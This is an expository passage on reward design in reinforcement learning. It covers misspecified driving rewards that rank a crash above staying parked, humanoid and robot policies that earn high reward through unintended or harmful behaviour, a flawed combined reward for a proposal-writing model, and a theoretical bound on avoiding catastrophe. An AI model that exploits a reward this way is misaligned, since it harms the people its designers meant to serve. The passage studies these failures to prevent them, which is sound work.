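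They compared three trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it stays parked. In the third, it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost everyone would rank the trips in that order. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

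The reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this can happen. The car gains 1 point for every metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' reading, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route ends with 501 points, while a parked car has none.

The other two rewards rank the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues tested their strengths of preference with the lottery method. They calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits for the full time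 limit of 20 seconds. Without discounting, the returns are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{success} &= 1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8,\\
\text{parked} &= -100 \times 0.01 = -1,\\
\text{crash} &= -10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1.
\end{aligned}$$

Let $q$ be the chance of a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$-1 = 0.8\,(1-q) - 10.1\,q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165.$$

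Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores higher than a car that stays parked. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving and staying parked score equally when the car crashes once every 110 metres.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards has a break-even crash rate 2,000 times as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The exact figures depend on their assumptions about speeds and distances, but the gap is so large that even sizable errors in those assumptions would not close it.

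The time limit also affects the accepted risk. The same publication used a limit of 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. If everything else stays the same, a parked car then scores −3 instead of −1, and the break-even risk rises to 35%. A designer who sets a time limit just to save computing time might double the accepted risk without noticing.

None of this is a limit of scalar rewards. If the collision penalty is $C$, the equation gives

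$$C = \frac{1.8}{q} - 0.9.$$

An ordinary Markov reward can express a preference with a break-even risk of one in a million if the penalty is about 1.8 million instead of 10.

However, such a reward may be hard to learn from. An untrained agent crashes often, so a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good driving policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Both suggestions make learning easier without changing the final objective.

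### How designers arrive at their numbers

Knox and colleagues learned from the designers how the rewards in eight of the publications were developed, and all eight were weighted sums adjusted by trial and error. This process can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and how it will work with other algorithms or training lengths is unknown.

At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded ways of driving instead of results. One penalized every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 or more publications in detail, and none described its hints about how to drive separately from the real goal.

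Even a reward for results can fail to reflect people's preferences. Suppose a taxi service earns points in proportion to the distance it covers towards the passenger's destination. A service that always stops halfway then has the same expected score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

A designer can look for such errors before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's rankings. The person compares pairs of trips, or lotteries over trips, and the designer checks how expected return ranks the same pairs. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree, $X$ pairs tie only under the reward and $Y$ pairs tie only for the person, the score is

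$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In one example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. Someone who ranks the three in that order agrees with the reward on every pair, so the score is 1. Adding a lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash tests how strong the preferences are, which the first three outcomes do not. The lottery's expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked, they disagree with the reward on one of the six pairs, and the score drops to $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

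The score counts all disagreements equally, so a mistake about a scratched door lowers it as much as a mistake about a fatal crash. In a study with 11 practitioners, those who could see the score were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained good agents than those who saw only the reward functions. They also reported less mental effort. The study was small, used a simple simulated world, and had participants choose among rewards rather than write them.

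*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains an agent with it and revises the code. Of 30 design choices for such systems, only four clearly helped. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights, so automation speeds up trial and error but mostly stays within this one simple form.

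High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour. On a benchmark with simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for the task, but two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the training. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A reward based on patients' preferences gave that robot a poor score.

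### When a combined reward reverses its priorities

Training a language model can involve several kinds of score at once. For a coding agent, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists the number of tests the code passes, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and a written set of principles for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. A designer who combines such scores has to choose a formula, which sets the priorities among them.

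*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals. Another language model scores each proposal 1 or 0 on each of nine items, depending on whether the proposal meets it. Five items are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a specific problem, awareness of risks, and a method that could test the claim. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length. The researchers call the reward lexicographic and say that a proposal must satisfy the primary items before the secondary ones count.

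The printed formula does something else. If a proposal meets $P$ primary items and $S$ secondary items, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4,\\ P + S & \text{if } P \le 3. \end{cases}$$

The secondary items therefore count only when a proposal misses at least two primary ones. The last column below shows a simple alternative, $5P + S$:

| Proposal | Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed reward | $5P + S$ |
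|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Proposal C misses two primary items but gets the highest printed reward. Proposal D meets no primary items but ties with B, which meets four. This is probably not a printing error, because the surrounding text describes the same rule. The stated reason for the rule is that once a proposal meets nearly all the primary items, dropping the secondary ones keeps them from diluting the signal. That reason doesn't account for the points a proposal loses when it reaches this threshold.

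The trained model still improved, with its proposals meeting an average of about 3.2 primary items after one round of revision, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. The formula allows this because every item counts equally up to three primary items. But a proposal with three primary and three secondary items earns 6, and meeting a fourth primary item would cut its reward to 4. Since the average proposal already met about three primary items, the formula may have held back further progress, but the researchers didn't test another formula.

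The alternative formula works because one primary item outweighs all four secondary items together. As with safety and deliveries, a finite weight can express strict priority when comparing individual proposals, but not when comparing averages over many of them.

A safety limit raises the same problem. If a response can earn up to 10 points for quality and loses 3 for being unsafe, an unsafe response with 9 points for quality scores 6 and beats a safe one with 5. To prevent this, the designer can make the penalty larger than any possible gain or remove unsafe options before scoring the rest. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* proposes the second approach but does not test it.

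### How much information a safe reward must carry

Each of these errors can be fixed once someone notices it. Marklund and colleagues argue that for a very capable agent there would be too many possible errors to find and fix in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward must contain.

In this model, the designer has a true reward $r^*$ for every complete outcome, but the agent maximizes an approximation $\hat r$. Any fixed-length message from which someone could construct $\hat r$ must be at least $I(r^*;\hat r)$ bits long, where $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$.

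Catastrophe means an expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the best an agent can do without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower benchmark is what an expert agent achieves by pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, because the agent might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

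If the agent avoids catastrophe, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average true reward at the lower benchmark plus half its standard deviation. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. It grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability that an expert agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. If every outcome is rarely attainable, the designer has to supply about $1/p$ safe alternatives.

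For example, let $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ be one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the reward must carry at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the designer needs millions or billions of such outcomes. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, a $D$ of one terabyte would require $\varepsilon$ to be about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. Their warning therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

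The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a reward fixed in advance. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, and they must not depend on which outcomes are attainable. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because it implies that knowing one crash is bad gives no information about how bad any other crash is.

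A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. Now $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ could stay tiny, and show that it does if the environment is deterministic and each group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if one broad group, such as "everything stays much as it is", is attainable almost everywhere, $p$ is close to 1 and billions of alternatives are no longer needed.

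A more expressive formalism doesn't avoid the limit, because the model already allows a separate reward for every complete history. It lets a designer specify more, but the designer still has to supply the information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward carrying very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only mildly. Training methods often do this by keeping a model close to its starting point or stopping early, though the agent may also achieve less. Another option, which the theorem doesn't cover, is to keep updating the reward as the agent acts, so that the designer can respond to plans nobody foresaw.

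### Choosing a formalism

A designer can begin with lotteries between outcomes. The parcel robot's owner values an on-time delivery at 1, a late one at 0.8 and no delivery at 0. The designer asks what risk of killing a pedestrian would make the owner indifferent between sending the robot out for an otherwise certain on-time delivery and keeping it at home. If the answer is one in a million, a death has a utility of −999,999.

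Few people can judge such small risks directly, so the designer might use money as a common unit, as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs \$11.60, which would match the owner's answer if an on-time delivery were worth the same amount.

The designer should next ask a question whose answer they can already predict. A late delivery is worth 0.8, so it should justify a risk of 0.8 in a million. If the owner's answer is far from that, either one of the answers is a mistake or the description of the outcomes is incomplete.

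To test whether preferences depend on history, the designer asks the same question again with a different past. This owner considers a guaranteed late delivery as good as an 80% chance of a punctual one. If the break-even point is still 80% after the parcel has spent a night in the depot, the reward doesn't need to depend on that night, though a night may need its own discount. If the break-even point falls to 72%, the state should include whether the parcel spent a night in the depot.

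To specify a threshold, the designer asks whether improvements stop mattering beyond some level and whether a good run can make up for a bad one. The second answer shows whether the threshold applies to each run or to an average. To specify priorities, the designer asks whether any benefit would justify a small enough risk. An owner who accepts one death in a million deliveries needs a large penalty for deaths rather than a lexicographic order.

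The answers point to the simplest formalism that fits:

| What the owner's answers show | Simplest formalism |
|---|---|
| Break-even points agree with one another and don't depend on the past | A Markov reward |
| Break-even points depend on the past | A Markov reward, with the relevant events recorded in the state |
| A limit applies to the total in each run | A Markov reward, with running totals in the state |
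| A limit applies to an average or a probability | A reward with a separate constraint |
| No benefit justifies any risk, however small | Rewards in lexicographic order |
| Priorities are likely to change after training | A vector of rewards |

More than one row can apply. If an owner cares about a night in the depot and also faces a legal limit on average noise, the designer needs both a record of the past and a constraint.

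Before training, the designer should calculate the returns of a few complete runs, including one in which the robot does nothing until time runs out and one in which it fails halfway. The designer should also check whether the robot could earn points by driving in circles, and whether two parts of the reward count the same damage twice. After training, the designer still needs to watch the robot, because a reward can't penalize harm that it doesn't measure. Knox and colleagues advise changing the reward only if the robot's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong results. If the robot just learns too slowly, the designer can add hints in a separate shaping reward, which leaves the original goal intact.
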